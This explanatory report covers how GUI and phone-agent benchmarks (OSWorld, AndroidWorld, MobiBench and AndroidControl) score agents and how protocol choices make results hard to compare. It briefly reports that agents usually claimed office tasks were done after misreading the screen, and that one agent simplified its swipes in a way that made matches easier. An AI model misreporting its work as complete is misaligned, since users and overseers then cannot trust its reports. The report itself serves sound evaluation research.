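# Benchmarks for GUI and mobile agents: how evaluation protocols shape the scores and whether they can be compared

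## What GUI agents are and what their benchmarks measure

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical user interface, the windows, icons, menus and buttons through which people use computers and phones. Many developers call the desktop kind a computer-use agent. A person asks for something in ordinary language, such as "turn off my seven o'clock alarm" or "submit this expense claim", and the agent taps, clicks and types to do it.

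Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check whether an agent completed each one. The most common figure is the success rate, the share of attempted tasks that the benchmark marks as completed. Success rates have risen very quickly since 2024, and some older tests now leave little room to measure further progress. The rates also depend heavily on which test researchers use and how they run it. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on one desktop benchmark and 20.6% on its much harder successor.

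### One task from start to finish

Suppose a model is given the instruction "Set an alarm for 6:30 tomorrow morning" on an Android phone. It operates the phone through a harness, the software that supplies its prompt, inputs, memory and tools, and executes its actions. The harness sends the model the instruction and a screenshot of the home screen, and the model returns an action, such as a tap at the position of the clock icon. The harness performs the tap, waits a moment and takes a new screenshot.

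The clock app may open on its stopwatch page because someone used that page last. In that case, the agent next taps "Alarm". It then taps the plus sign, selects the hour and minutes, and taps "OK". Once the new alarm appears in the list, the model signals that it has finished, and the loop ends. The loop also ends if the agent gives up or runs out of steps.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, a benchmark for phone agents, write this loop as a formula. Without the personal data that they add for their own tests, it is:

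aₜ ~ π(a | g, oₜ, hₜ)

Here g is the instruction, oₜ is the screenshot at step t, and hₜ is the history of earlier steps. The agent, π, assigns a probability to each available action and samples the next action, aₜ, from those probabilities. The same agent can therefore take two different routes through the same task and succeed on only one of them.

The screenshot shows only part of the phone's state. An alarm for 6:30 may already exist further down the list, or the alarm volume may be at zero. Chen and colleagues therefore define completion by the phone's underlying state, which the benchmark's software can inspect even when the agent cannot.

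### Three kinds of test

The narrowest kind of test measures grounding, the ability to find the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. In ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, the model receives a screenshot of professional software and a short description of a target, and has to point to the target. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 92.7% for the new model without extra tools, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A result like this shows that a model can find the right button when told which one is wanted. The test doesn't measure whether the model would have picked that button itself or noticed that the click did nothing.

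Benchmarks built from recorded demonstrations come closer to testing a whole task. Android in the Wild (2023) and AndroidControl (2024) store the screens and actions from phone tasks. The test shows the model a stored screen and compares its proposed action with the stored one, a method that Chen and colleagues call action matching. This kind of offline benchmark doesn't have to run any apps, so it needs few resources, is repeatable and can be very large. Android in the Wild, for example, has about 30,000 instructions.

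Tests that compare an agent's actions with a recording can penalize valid alternatives, because most tasks have more than one good route. If the person in the recording opened the clock from its icon, an agent that searches for "clock" may lose the point, although its route works just as well. These tests also show the next stored screen after a wrong answer, as if the agent had acted correctly, so they never test the agent in the situations its own errors create.

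In an online benchmark, the agent acts in a running device or virtual machine, and a checker (a program, a model or a person) decides at the end whether it completed the task. OSWorld, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld work this way. Only this kind of test can show that an agent can carry out an instruction from start to finish, including recovering from its own errors. It is also by far the most expensive kind. XLANG Lab reported that its best configuration on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task.

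A live test usually doesn't show why an agent failed. Dong (2026) criticizes checks of the final result for this in *OSWorld-Pro*, because an agent that mistypes needs a different fix from one that misclicks. Dong's benchmark has more than 300 tasks with over 2,800 subgoals, and language models judge whether the agent reached each one.

### The main live benchmarks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the standard desktop test. It has 369 tasks in real applications, including the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and the Chrome browser. Each task has a configuration file that sets up its initial state, meaning the files, data, open windows and settings present when the task begins. Once the agent stops, the benchmark software does any necessary clean-up, such as saving an open document, then fetches the relevant files and information and runs an evaluation function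 on them. For a spreadsheet task, the function might compare the cells of the saved file with the expected values. OSWorld has 134 such functions.

In 2024, the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested on OSWorld completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. The agents struggled mostly with grounding and with knowing how the software worked. These figures are now out of date, and the team released a repaired version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. The team accepts results on either 369 or 361 tasks, because eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start for network reasons.

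AndroidWorld, which Rawles and colleagues released in 2024, is the closest equivalent for phones. It covers 20 apps with 116 task templates, such as "create a contact called X with the number Y". The benchmark fills in random details for each run, so an agent can't pass by repeating one memorised sequence of taps and words. Programs check the resulting state of the device.

Kong and colleagues' MobileWorld (2025) keeps the live Android device and the programmed checks, and adds instructions with missing details that the agent has to notice and ask a simulated user about. KnowU-Bench extends MobileWorld from 20 apps to 23 and adds requests such as "order me lunch", where the right answer depends on the user's habits. Chen and colleagues found in April 2026 that strong models did well on clearly specified tasks but lost about 30% on average when success required knowing the user's preferences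 or judging when to step in. A high score on explicit phone instructions is therefore weak evidence about an agent's value as a personal assistant.

OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, has 108 desktop tasks that are much longer than those in the original OSWorld. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, up from roughly two minutes. In one task, the agent must submit a reimbursement claim by following a PDF guide and operating an old-fashioned web portal. It has to find the correct amount among messy receipts, trace the orders through an email account and a bank account, and recover employee details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes the task, and the documents contain an inconsistency that it should raise with the user.

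To keep such tasks repeatable, XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. The checker tests the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The strict score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, charts the strict score. An agent that completes the claim but attaches one wrong receipt would get most of the partial credit but no credit on the strict score.

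### Where scores stand in late 2026

Short desktop tasks are close to solved. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a run from 1 August. Claude Fable 5 is an end-to-end model, meaning a single model that reads the screen and chooses each action itself. The top entry, the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2% on 25 July. It is an agent framework, a system that combines several models or modules, and it could also act by writing code, which the Claude run could not. Both scores are well above the human score of 72%, but that score comes from the 2024 version of the tasks, so the comparison is rough.

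Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The firm built 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and found in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The models lost points mostly by misreading the screen, and they usually still reported the work as done.

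Agents' scores on OSWorld 2.0 still have room to improve. The results are scattered across company announcements, a leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, and the tracking site Steel.dev, which lists who ran each test and how. Snorkel AI is a data company and a partner in the benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Date | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June 2026 | XLANG Lab, official settings |
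| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | September 2026 | OpenAI, only tasks that work without internet access |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | September 2026 | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading, according to Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | by 27 November 2026 | Google, tasks without internet access, best of three runs, according to Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | listed on 5 December 2026 | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |
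| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | listed on 5 December 2026 | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |

Agents have improved a lot since June. On the strict measure, even the lower of the two Claude Opus 5 results is 1.5 times the best result at the benchmark's release. The exact size of the improvement is harder to determine, because the last two rows have the same model, effort setting and tool setting but differ by 13 points in completed tasks. Snorkel AI gives no reason for the difference.

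The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026, and neither was on Snorkel AI's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard on 5 December. Snorkel AI lists both on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long professional tasks, with 46.9% for Fable 5.2 and 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores are only indirect evidence of how well the models use graphical interfaces, because XLANG Lab counted graphical software as the main tool in just 34% of that benchmark's public tasks.

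### The parts of an evaluation protocol

A score measures the share of a set of tasks that an agent completed under particular conditions. It is only a sign of the broader capability that people care about, such as doing office work on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8's scores of 83.5% and 20.6% are both correct, but the first comes from tasks of about two minutes in one or two applications and the second from long workflows. In those workflows, the agents that XLANG Lab tested typically handled each click well enough but lost track of constraints, missed new messages and skipped the final check. In the lab's analysis of task length, no model completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

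An agent can also earn much of its score on a GUI benchmark without using the graphical interface. XLANG Lab classed 78% of GPT-5.5's effort on OSWorld 2.0 as writing code, calling programming interfaces or handling files directly. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort that way and another 37% on the graphical interface. These figures come from one run per model, so the exact shares may shift, but the gap is wide. Somebody who wants an agent for a program that can only be used through its graphical interface would learn less from GPT-5.5's score than from Claude's.

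All the choices that turn an agent into a score make up the evaluation protocol. XLANG Lab's runs from June 2026 illustrate the parts:

- The tasks, including which release of them and whether the tester leaves any out. XLANG Lab ran all 108, in the release of 24 June.
- The environment and the initial state. Here the agents worked in virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, with files, accounts and old messages already in place.
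- The inputs. These agents received screenshots only. Other tests add the accessibility tree, the operating system's text description of the elements on a screen.
- The allowed actions, and the rest of the harness. Claude models acted through Anthropic's own computer-use tool, and the others wrote short pieces of Python code that moved the mouse and pressed keys. Some runs allowed several actions per step. The harness paused for three seconds after each action.
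- The limits. XLANG Lab tested budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and capped the length of the model's output. Other protocols limit time, money or the number of attempts.
- The checker. Programs did most of the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the parts that needed interpretation, which carry 11.5% of the total score.
- The averaging. A tester can count only complete tasks or give partial credit, and can report one run, the mean of several or the best.

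Two published scores are comparable only if these choices match or the differences between them don't matter much. The differences may matter a great deal for two partial scores in the table above, 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, an apparent lead of 5.3 points for Fable. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access.

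A third model, Claude Opus 5, appears in both companies' comparisons. It scores 75.4% in Anthropic's table, which the software company Vellum reproduces, and 70.2% in OpenAI's, where the benchmark's creators ran it under the official settings. This 5.2-point gap is almost exactly as large as Fable's apparent lead over Astra. Fable 5.1 may still be the better agent, but comparing the two headline figures can't establish that.

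## Scoring single actions: click targets and recorded demonstrations

The smallest action a GUI benchmark can score is one click. For a grounding test, annotators mark a target area on a screenshot and write a short description of it, such as "the button that adds an alarm". The model's answer is correct if its click position is inside that area. Even with this simple rule, researchers who rerun published grounding tests sometimes get scores that differ from the originals by several points.

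### From the model's answer to a hit or a miss

A model answers in text, so the testing software first has to extract the click position with a parser. One model may write "click(500, 842)", another may return the corners of a box, and a third may reason for a paragraph before giving any numbers. If the parser expects a different format, it marks a correct answer as a failure.

The software then converts the numbers into pixels on the original screenshot. Models give these numbers on different scales. Dorka, Marecki and Anwar (2024), in *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant*, trained a phone agent to give positions from 0 to 99 on each axis, so "tap at 7 90" means a point near the left edge and most of the way down. Other models use a scale from 0 to 1000, or pixel positions in a shrunken copy of the screenshot. The last step is the point-in-box test, which counts the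 click as a hit if it falls inside the target's box.

Suppose the screenshot of the clock app is 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. The plus button occupies the pixels from 470 to 610 across and from 1,950 to 2,090 down. A model that uses the 0–1000 scale answers (500, 842). The correct conversion is:

x = 500 / 1000 × 1,080 = 540

y = 842 / 1000 × 2,400 ≈ 2,021

This point is almost at the center of the button. If the software skips the conversion and reads the answer as pixels, it places the click at (500, 842), more than 1,100 pixels above the button, and marks a miss.

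The mistake barely changes the horizontal position, because 1,080 is close to 1,000. Clicks on some large targets near the top of the screen would still count as hits. This kind of scale error therefore lowers a score without reducing it to zero, and the result can look like that of a mediocre model. The error is larger on a desktop screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, where every misread click lands in the top-left 12% of the image's area.

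Benchmark designers also choose which area counts as a correct tap. In a task from *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark built on Chinese phone apps, the agent has to open "My Favorites" and can tap either the words or the star icon next to them. The benchmark checks for a tap inside a box that contains both. If the box covered only the words, an agent would fail for tapping the star, even though that works just as well.

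In *MobileRL* (2025), the model predicts a box instead of a point, and the answer is correct if the recorded tap falls inside that box. This rule favors larger boxes, and a box covering the whole screen would always pass. Training the model on the boxes of real screen elements limits the problem, but the score still doesn't measure quite the same skill as an ordinary test, which checks whether a predicted point falls inside the target's box.

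### Rerunning published grounding tests

*ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawGUI-Eval, software that splits an evaluation into three stages. The inference stage runs the model and saves its raw answers. The judging stage parses each answer and marks it right or wrong. Most grounding benchmarks share a point-in-box judge. OSWorld-G's judge also handles irregular target areas and refusals, and AndroidControl's compares several kinds of action. The metric stage averages the marks overall and by platform, element type and task category.

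Because of this separation, a researcher who discovers a scale error can correct the judge and mark the saved answers again without rerunning the model. Tang and colleagues also released their saved answers, so other people can check the judging.

They fixed the settings for each model and compared their results with 48 published scores on five grounding benchmarks. By their count they reproduced 46 of them, or 95.8%. The two misses were both on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test on screenshots of professional software. Their criterion is one-sided, however. A result counts as reproduced if it is at most two points below the published score or anywhere above it. Five of the 48 results differ from the published score by more than two points:

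| Model | Benchmark | Published | Rerun | Difference | Counted as reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 49.60 | 42.06 | −7.54 | No |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 48.50 | 43.90 | −4.60 | No |
| MAI-UI-8B | OSWorld-G | 60.10 | 63.23 | +3.13 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | ScreenSpot-Pro | 72.70 | 75.08 | +2.38 | Yes |
| MAI-UI-2B | OSWorld-G | 52.00 | 54.17 | +2.17 | Yes |

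With a two-point limit in both directions, the count would be 43 of 48, or about 90%. Of the reruns, 34 came within one point of the published score. Published grounding scores are therefore mostly repeatable when the settings are known. The exceptions matter because many papers report improvements of only a few points. The drop for UI-TARS is large enough to put it behind models it had led.

Tang and colleagues blame the two misses on settings that the models' developers never disclosed. They say prompt format, coordinate convention, image resolution and sampling can each shift a score by several points. This is plausible, but they don't vary these settings one at a time, so the comparison can't show which of them lowered UI-TARS's score by 7.54 points.

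Reproducing a published score doesn't prove that the developers used the same method. Tang and colleagues recovered the published scores for Gemini and ByteDance's Seed 1.8 using a two-stage "zoom" procedure, in which the software crops the screenshot before the model points to the target, but they didn't know how the developers had run their tests. Because each model has its own settings, the table compares models together with those settings. This is reasonable for finding the best available performance but less so for comparing the models alone.

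### Matching an action against a recording

Tests built from recorded demonstrations have to score more than clicks. For *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people to carry out instructions on emulated phones and recorded their actions. Each action has a type, such as a gesture, typing or pressing "home". A gesture also has the positions where the finger touched and left the screen, and a typing action has the text. A tap is a gesture that starts and ends in almost the same place.

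To score a step, the software compares the agent's action type with the recorded type, then compares the arguments, meaning the position, direction or text that goes with it. Let mₜ be 1 if everything matches at step t and 0 otherwise. For a task with T steps:

step accuracy = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T) / T

whole-task success = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T

An agent that gets four steps of a five-step task right has a step accuracy of 80% and a whole-task score of zero. In *MobiBench*'s tests of phone agents (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), the best set-up for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 81.06% of steps right but completed only 42.72% of tasks. The tasks averaged 8.2 steps. If every task had been that length and errors had been independent across steps, the agent would have completed only about 18% of them. In practice, errors are concentrated in some tasks, so neither measure can be reliably calculated from the other.

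Some papers report only whether the agent chose the right type of action, which is much easier than getting the whole action right. *AnchorGUI* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for AITZ, a set of recorded phone tasks. GPT-4o chose the right type in 70.0% of steps but got the whole action right in only 35.3%. The specialized model UI-TARS-7B scored just 1.7 points higher on type (71.7%) but 20 points higher on whole actions (55.3%).

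Scores also depend on the instruction the agent receives. *UI-AGILE* (2025) describes two settings for AndroidControl, the other large set of phone recordings. In the Low setting, the agent receives an instruction for each step. In the High setting, it receives only the overall goal and has to work out the next action from what has happened so far. UI-AGILE's 7B model got 77.6% of steps right in the Low setting and 60.6% in the High setting.

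Papers use the term "success rate" in different ways. *UI-AGILE* uses it for the share of correct steps. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of tasks in which every step is correct, but its numbers fit the first definition better. On the easier setting of a corrected version of AndroidControl, it lists GPT-5 at 29.6% success and 16.1% grounding accuracy. A model that misplaces about five in six taps is very unlikely to get every step right in three out of ten multi-step tasks.

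Published scores for the same model can differ widely. Kang and colleagues report a success rate of 24.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, while Jin and colleagues report 70.0% exact matches. Both gave the model only the overall goal as its instruction, and it chose the right action type at nearly the same rate, in 71.2% of steps in the first test and 71.8% in the second. The tests used different versions of the dataset and different prompts, and neither paper isolates the cause of the gap.

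The action types agree, so most of the difference must come from the arguments. Kang and colleagues report a grounding accuracy of 27.9% for the model, or 51.9% with step-by-step instructions. Tang and colleagues measured 94.26% for it on ScreenSpot-V2, a plain pointing test. Choosing a target within a task is harder than pointing to one from a description, but a coordinate error like the one in the alarm example could produce the same pattern, so anyone comparing these numbers should check the raw clicks first.

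### How close a tap has to be

The two main sets of phone recordings have different rules for what counts as the same action. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), which introduced AndroidControl, set the rules for that dataset.

| Action | Android in the Wild | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | Within 14% of the screen from the recorded tap, or in the same detected box after enlarging the box to 240% | Anywhere inside the target element's box |
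| Swipe | Same axis of movement | Same type and arguments |
| Going back | Its own action type | The "back" action, or a tap on the on-screen Back button |
| Opening an app | Has no separate action, so a tap on the icon follows the tap rule | The "open app" action, or a tap on an element whose text matches the app's name |

Android in the Wild gives positions as fractions of the screen's width and height. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the 14% tolerance is about 150 pixels left or right and 336 pixels up or down. Away from the edges, it covers an oval that takes up about 6% of the screen.

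Suppose a recorded task has five steps, one of which is a tap on "Sound" in a settings list with rows 150 pixels high. The agent gets the other four steps right but taps "Display", two rows further down, which would open the wrong menu on a real phone. Under the Android in the Wild rule, the tap matches because it is 300 pixels from the recorded one, so the agent scores 100% on steps and is credited with completing the task. Under the AndroidControl rule, the tap is wrong because it is outside the target's box, so the same five actions score 80% on steps and zero for the task.

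The AndroidControl rule can also be more lenient. If the recorded tap is at the left end of a wide row and the agent taps the right end, both taps usually do the same thing. AndroidControl accepts the agent's tap because it is in the same box. The Android in the Wild rule may reject it, because the taps are too far apart and the detected box may surround only the words.

The boxes in Android in the Wild are less reliable than those in AndroidControl. Rawles and colleagues derived them from screenshots with software that recognizes text and icons, which misreads some characters and doesn't always group text properly. *Tell Me What's Next* (2024) reports that human taps sometimes fall outside every box on the screen, and that this happens more often in Android in the Wild because of how its boxes were made. A wide tolerance makes up for the missing boxes but also counts some wrong taps as correct.

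An agent can also gain points by simplifying its swipes. Dorka and colleagues warn that an earlier agent, Auto-UI, reduced every swipe to one of four directions, which made a match much easier because the scoring checks only the axis of movement. A task on a real phone may need a diagonal swipe or one of a particular length, for example to drag an icon. Dorka and colleagues include Auto-UI's score of 74.3% in their table, next to 78.9% for their own best model, but mark it as not directly comparable.

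*Lightweight Neural App Control* (2024) scores typed text with a relaxed version of AndroidControl scoring, which accepts the text if its Jaccard index with the recorded text is above 0.5. The index divides what the two texts share by everything that appears in either. In one example, the singular form of a search term passes because it should give the same search results, while "Detroit" fails where the recording has "Las Vegas".

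GUIOdyssey, a set of recordings that span several apps, compares individual characters instead. According to Kang and colleagues, it accepts text with a similarity above 0.5, based on how many characters would have to change to turn one text into the other. This allows for typing errors, but it can also allow errors that matter. "7:30" differs from "6:30" in one character out of four, so its similarity is 0.75 and an agent that typed the wrong alarm time would pass.

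### Errors in the recorded answers

A precise scoring rule doesn't help if the recorded answer is wrong. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) estimate that about 30% of AndroidControl has unclear instructions, steps with several good answers of which only one is recorded, or recorded actions that are incorrect. They became suspicious of the data when training on more of it sometimes made their models worse.

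Leung and colleagues looked for errors by running three agents (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) and collecting the tasks that all three failed. A language model then classified the problem in each task and proposed a new instruction or answer, and human experts checked a large random sample of these proposals. Leung and colleagues also changed the scoring to accept a tap anywhere inside the target's box. With both changes, Qwen3-VL-235B's score on the harder tasks rose by about 15 points to 76.5%, and the score of the much smaller InfiGUI-R1-3B rose by about 11 points to more than 70%.

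Part of these gains may come from a baseline that was stricter than AndroidControl's published rule. Leung and colleagues describe the original scoring as a comparison of exact points, often with no tolerance, but the published rule accepts any tap inside the target's box.

The search for errors also misses steps where the recorded answer is wrong and one of the three agents gives the same wrong answer, because nobody reviews a step that an agent seems to have got right. Corrections can therefore give agents credit they were wrongly denied, but they rarely remove undeserved credit. AndroidControl very probably underrates good agents, but the corrected scores are likely to be somewhat too high, especially for the three agents used to select the tasks.

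### Accepting more than one action

MobiBench, the phone benchmark from Im and colleagues, keeps the stored screens but lists several acceptable actions for each, to avoid penalizing valid alternative routes. It has 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 4,173 screenshots and 12,339 accepted actions, or 2.95 per step on average.

Im and colleagues took the tasks and their original routes from four earlier datasets. Two language models suggested other actions that might work at each step. Human annotators removed the bad suggestions and added any good ones that were missing, and a majority vote among three people decided which to keep. For the AndroidWorld tasks, this method required visiting 991 pages, while they estimate that recording every full route would have required about 6,533.

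During a test, a step is correct if the agent's proposed action is on the list. Whichever acceptable action the agent chose, the benchmark then shows the next screen of the original route and rewrites the agent's history to match that route. One unacceptable action fails the whole task.

Im and colleagues argue that a dataset with a single answer per step has "up to a 66% chance" of penalizing a valid action. The figure is 1 − 1/2.95, which assumes that an agent picks among the valid actions at random. Agents and people both tend to prefer the obvious route, so the real rate should be lower. A direct comparison is more informative. Im and colleagues took M3A, a simple agent released with AndroidWorld, ran it with GPT-4.1 on 105 AndroidWorld tasks, and scored it in four ways:

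| Scoring method | All 105 tasks | 16 tasks with the most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded path | 16.18% | 29.16% |
| Several accepted actions per step (MobiBench) | 33.97% | 47.91% |
| AndroidWorld's live checker | 30.63% | 14.58% |
| Human judges, who reviewed the live runs | 32.27% | 17.36% |

With the same agent and tasks, the looser rule more than doubled the score. It also brought the overall result close to the human judges' result, while scoring against the single recorded path gave only about half of that. This is strong evidence that scoring against one recorded path can badly underrate an agent that can complete tasks by a different route.

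Im and colleagues describe the result as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. The figure measures how close the two average success rates are (33.97 is 5.3% higher than 32.27), not the share of tasks on which MobiBench and the judges gave the same verdict. Two methods can have similar averages and still disagree about many tasks.

The last column shows that this happens to some extent. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, MobiBench gave the agent 47.91% and the judges gave it 17.36%, a surplus of about five tasks. On the other 89 tasks, MobiBench passed about three fewer than the judges did. These errors largely cancel in the average, but they might not for another agent or mix of tasks.

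The overrating occurs because the benchmark returns the agent to the recorded route after each step. People who record a task tend to take the shortest route. An agent might choose a longer one, for example by opening a chain of menus instead of using the search bar. Its first tap is acceptable, so it gets credit, but the benchmark then puts it back on the short route and it never has to find its way through the menus. This probably happens more often on crowded screens, because they offer more routes.

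Like other tests on stored screens, MobiBench can't test recovery from mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong page can't press "back", because no stored screen exists for that page. Crashes, advertisements and unexpected pop-ups are missing for the same reason. These gaps can make the benchmark harder than real use, while the short routes make it easier. Which effect is larger depends on the agent.

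Stored screens still have large practical advantages. Im and colleagues found that live testing was about five times slower, and AndroidWorld's checks for 116 tasks needed more than 17,000 lines of code. MobiBench is good for quickly comparing many versions of an agent, and Im and colleagues used it to test different combinations of screen descriptions, memory and prompts. But its scores are weaker evidence of how often an agent would complete tasks on a real phone.

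### Opening the app and declaring the task finished

Two steps have an outsized effect on MobiBench scores. Each task begins with an "open app" action and ends with "finish", by which the agent signals that it has completed the task. Im and colleagues tested four small models with and without these steps:

| Model | Whole-task success | Without "open app" and "finish" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.35% | 29.33% |
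| GUI-Owl 7B | 0.00% | 36.22% |
| UI-Genie 7B | 1.58% | 38.98% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 7.68% | 32.09% |

The first is a general model, and the other three are versions of it fine-tuned (trained further) to operate interfaces. Im and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data is unbalanced. A task may contain many taps but only one opening and one ending, so a model gets little practice at those two actions. They recommend adding more examples of both.

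Another possibility is that the models learned different conventions. MobiBench's prompt tells agents always to use "open app" and never to look for an icon by hand. The prompt in *PrecogUI* (2026), a paper on another phone agent, instead tells the agent to swipe through the home screens and tap the center of the icon. AndroidControl treats opening an app and tapping its icon as equivalent if the icon's text matches the app's name. A model trained to tap icons would fail the first step of a MobiBench task unless the annotators had also accepted the tap.

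The way recordings end varies as much as the way they begin. AndroidControl's annotators had no "finish" action to choose. Kang and colleagues' training data has no ending action either, and they add "terminate", "answer" and "status" only when they test on AndroidWorld. Android in the Wild uses "task complete" and "task impossible". A model can stop at the right step and still lose the point if the scoring software doesn't recognize how it signals the end.

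GUI-Owl's score of zero helps to distinguish the explanations. In 184 of the 508 tasks (36.22%), it got every step right except the opening, the ending or both. Its accuracy was 61.30% over all steps and 69.02% without the opening and ending steps. If those account for two of the average 8.2 steps per task, GUI-Owl must have got about 37% of them right. With errors spread at random, it should have passed around 25 of the 184 tasks. It passed none, which suggests that it often got one of the two steps right and almost always failed the other. A clash of conventions would produce this pattern, but so would a model that never learned to stop.

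GUI-Owl-7B's live results make the second reading unlikely. Kang and colleagues list it at 54.3% on AndroidWorld, where an agent also has to reach the right app and signal that it has finished. A model that completes more than half of those tasks can evidently do both, at least with suitable software around it. Timing may also contribute, because an agent on a live phone can usually look around for another step or two before stopping without doing harm. In MobiBench, one extra swipe on the last screen fails the task unless the annotators listed it.

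Conventions can't fully explain the trouble with endings, because models without special GUI training have it too. GPT-4.1 mini had MobiBench's own instructions and no GUI training that might conflict with them. Working from a text description of the screen, it scored 5.91%, which rose to 34.06% when Im and colleagues left only "finish" out of the scoring. When the model was given summaries of its earlier steps and prompted to reason before acting, it scored 32.68% with "finish" and 43.11% without it. The gap shrank from 28 points to 10, so some of the difficulty was probably in recognizing from a poor record of earlier steps that the task was done.

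For the fine-tuned models, then, a mismatch of conventions is more likely to be the main cause, and fixing it with extra training examples may take a lot of work. Researchers could test this more easily by rescoring the models' saved answers, counting a tap on the correct app icon as "open app" and translating each model's own ending signal into "finish". If GUI-Owl's result stayed near zero, the training data would be the more likely cause.

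## Live test environments: setup, reset and changes over time

A live test doesn't need a list of acceptable taps, but the benchmark has to reset the software to the same state before every attempt, on every tester's machine, for as long as people use the benchmark. A small setup error can make an agent fail the task before it has done anything.

### One task in a virtual machine

In one OSWorld task, a document is open in LibreOffice Writer, and the user asks the agent to copy a picture from the desktop to the position of the cursor. The cursor should be on the ninth line. The benchmark software runs a task like this in six steps:

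1. It reads the task's configuration file, starts a virtual machine and reverts it to a snapshot, which is a stored copy of the machine's complete state.
2. It downloads the task's files to the host computer and copies them into the virtual machine.
3. It opens the document and presses the "down" key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor from the first line to the ninth.
4. It hands control to the agent, which works until it stops or runs out of steps.
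5. It saves the document if necessary, copies the result back to the host computer and runs the checker.
6. Before the next task, it reverts the machine to a snapshot, which erases everything the agent did.

If Writer is still loading during the third step, the key presses have no effect and the cursor stays on the first line. An agent that then puts the picture on the first line has done what the user asked, but it fails if the checker expects the picture on the ninth. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that such timing problems broke the setup of multiple tasks.

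A separate snapshot for each task, taken with the document open and the cursor in place, would avoid the problem. Xie and colleagues decided against this in *OSWorld* because each snapshot would take up gigabytes and the benchmark has 302 different initial states. Their software instead rebuilds each initial state from a shared snapshot with a short script, which has to work every time.

Other systems need different kinds of reset. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers six platforms. The benchmark reverts a snapshot on Linux, restores a clean copy of the disk on Windows, and clones a fresh virtual machine for macOS or a fresh simulator for the iPhone. On Android, it resets the apps and the device through a debugging connection.

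None of these methods can reset anything outside the machine. A file in an online account remains after the reset, and a website may still have a record of recently blocking the tester's network address. OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline* tells testers to register their own accounts for the Google Drive tasks, because two people using the same account could undo each other's setup.

### When the machine affects the score

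XLANG Lab moved OSWorld to Amazon's cloud so that testers could run up to 50 machines at once, which cut an evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes. The move also introduced delays, because the cloud service loads a virtual disk piece by piece as programs need it. LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time, and an agent that sees an empty desktop during that minute may waste steps waiting or try to open the program again. The lab halved the size of the disk image, adjusted the disk speed and tuned the pauses between actions for different types of Amazon machine. The lab writes that before these changes it saw situations where ["machine performance correlates with evaluation results"].

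Missing fonts can also affect the result by making a correct slide differ from the checker's reference copy. If a presentation uses a font that the machine doesn't have, LibreOffice substitutes another, which may change the line breaks and spacing. XLANG Lab fixed this by installing all the fonts that the document and presentation tasks need.

Network blocks are harder to fix. Some sites in OSWorld's tasks flagged the agent as a bot, and others refused connections from particular IP addresses or countries. OSWorld's files were on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people requested them, so the lab moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

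XLANG Lab doesn't report how much each of these faults lowered scores. *WAREX* (2025) stress-tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark with its own copies of websites, by interrupting them with network errors. The success rate fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, and agents often declared the task impossible straight away. Ordinary test runs have far fewer errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much faults usually lower published scores.

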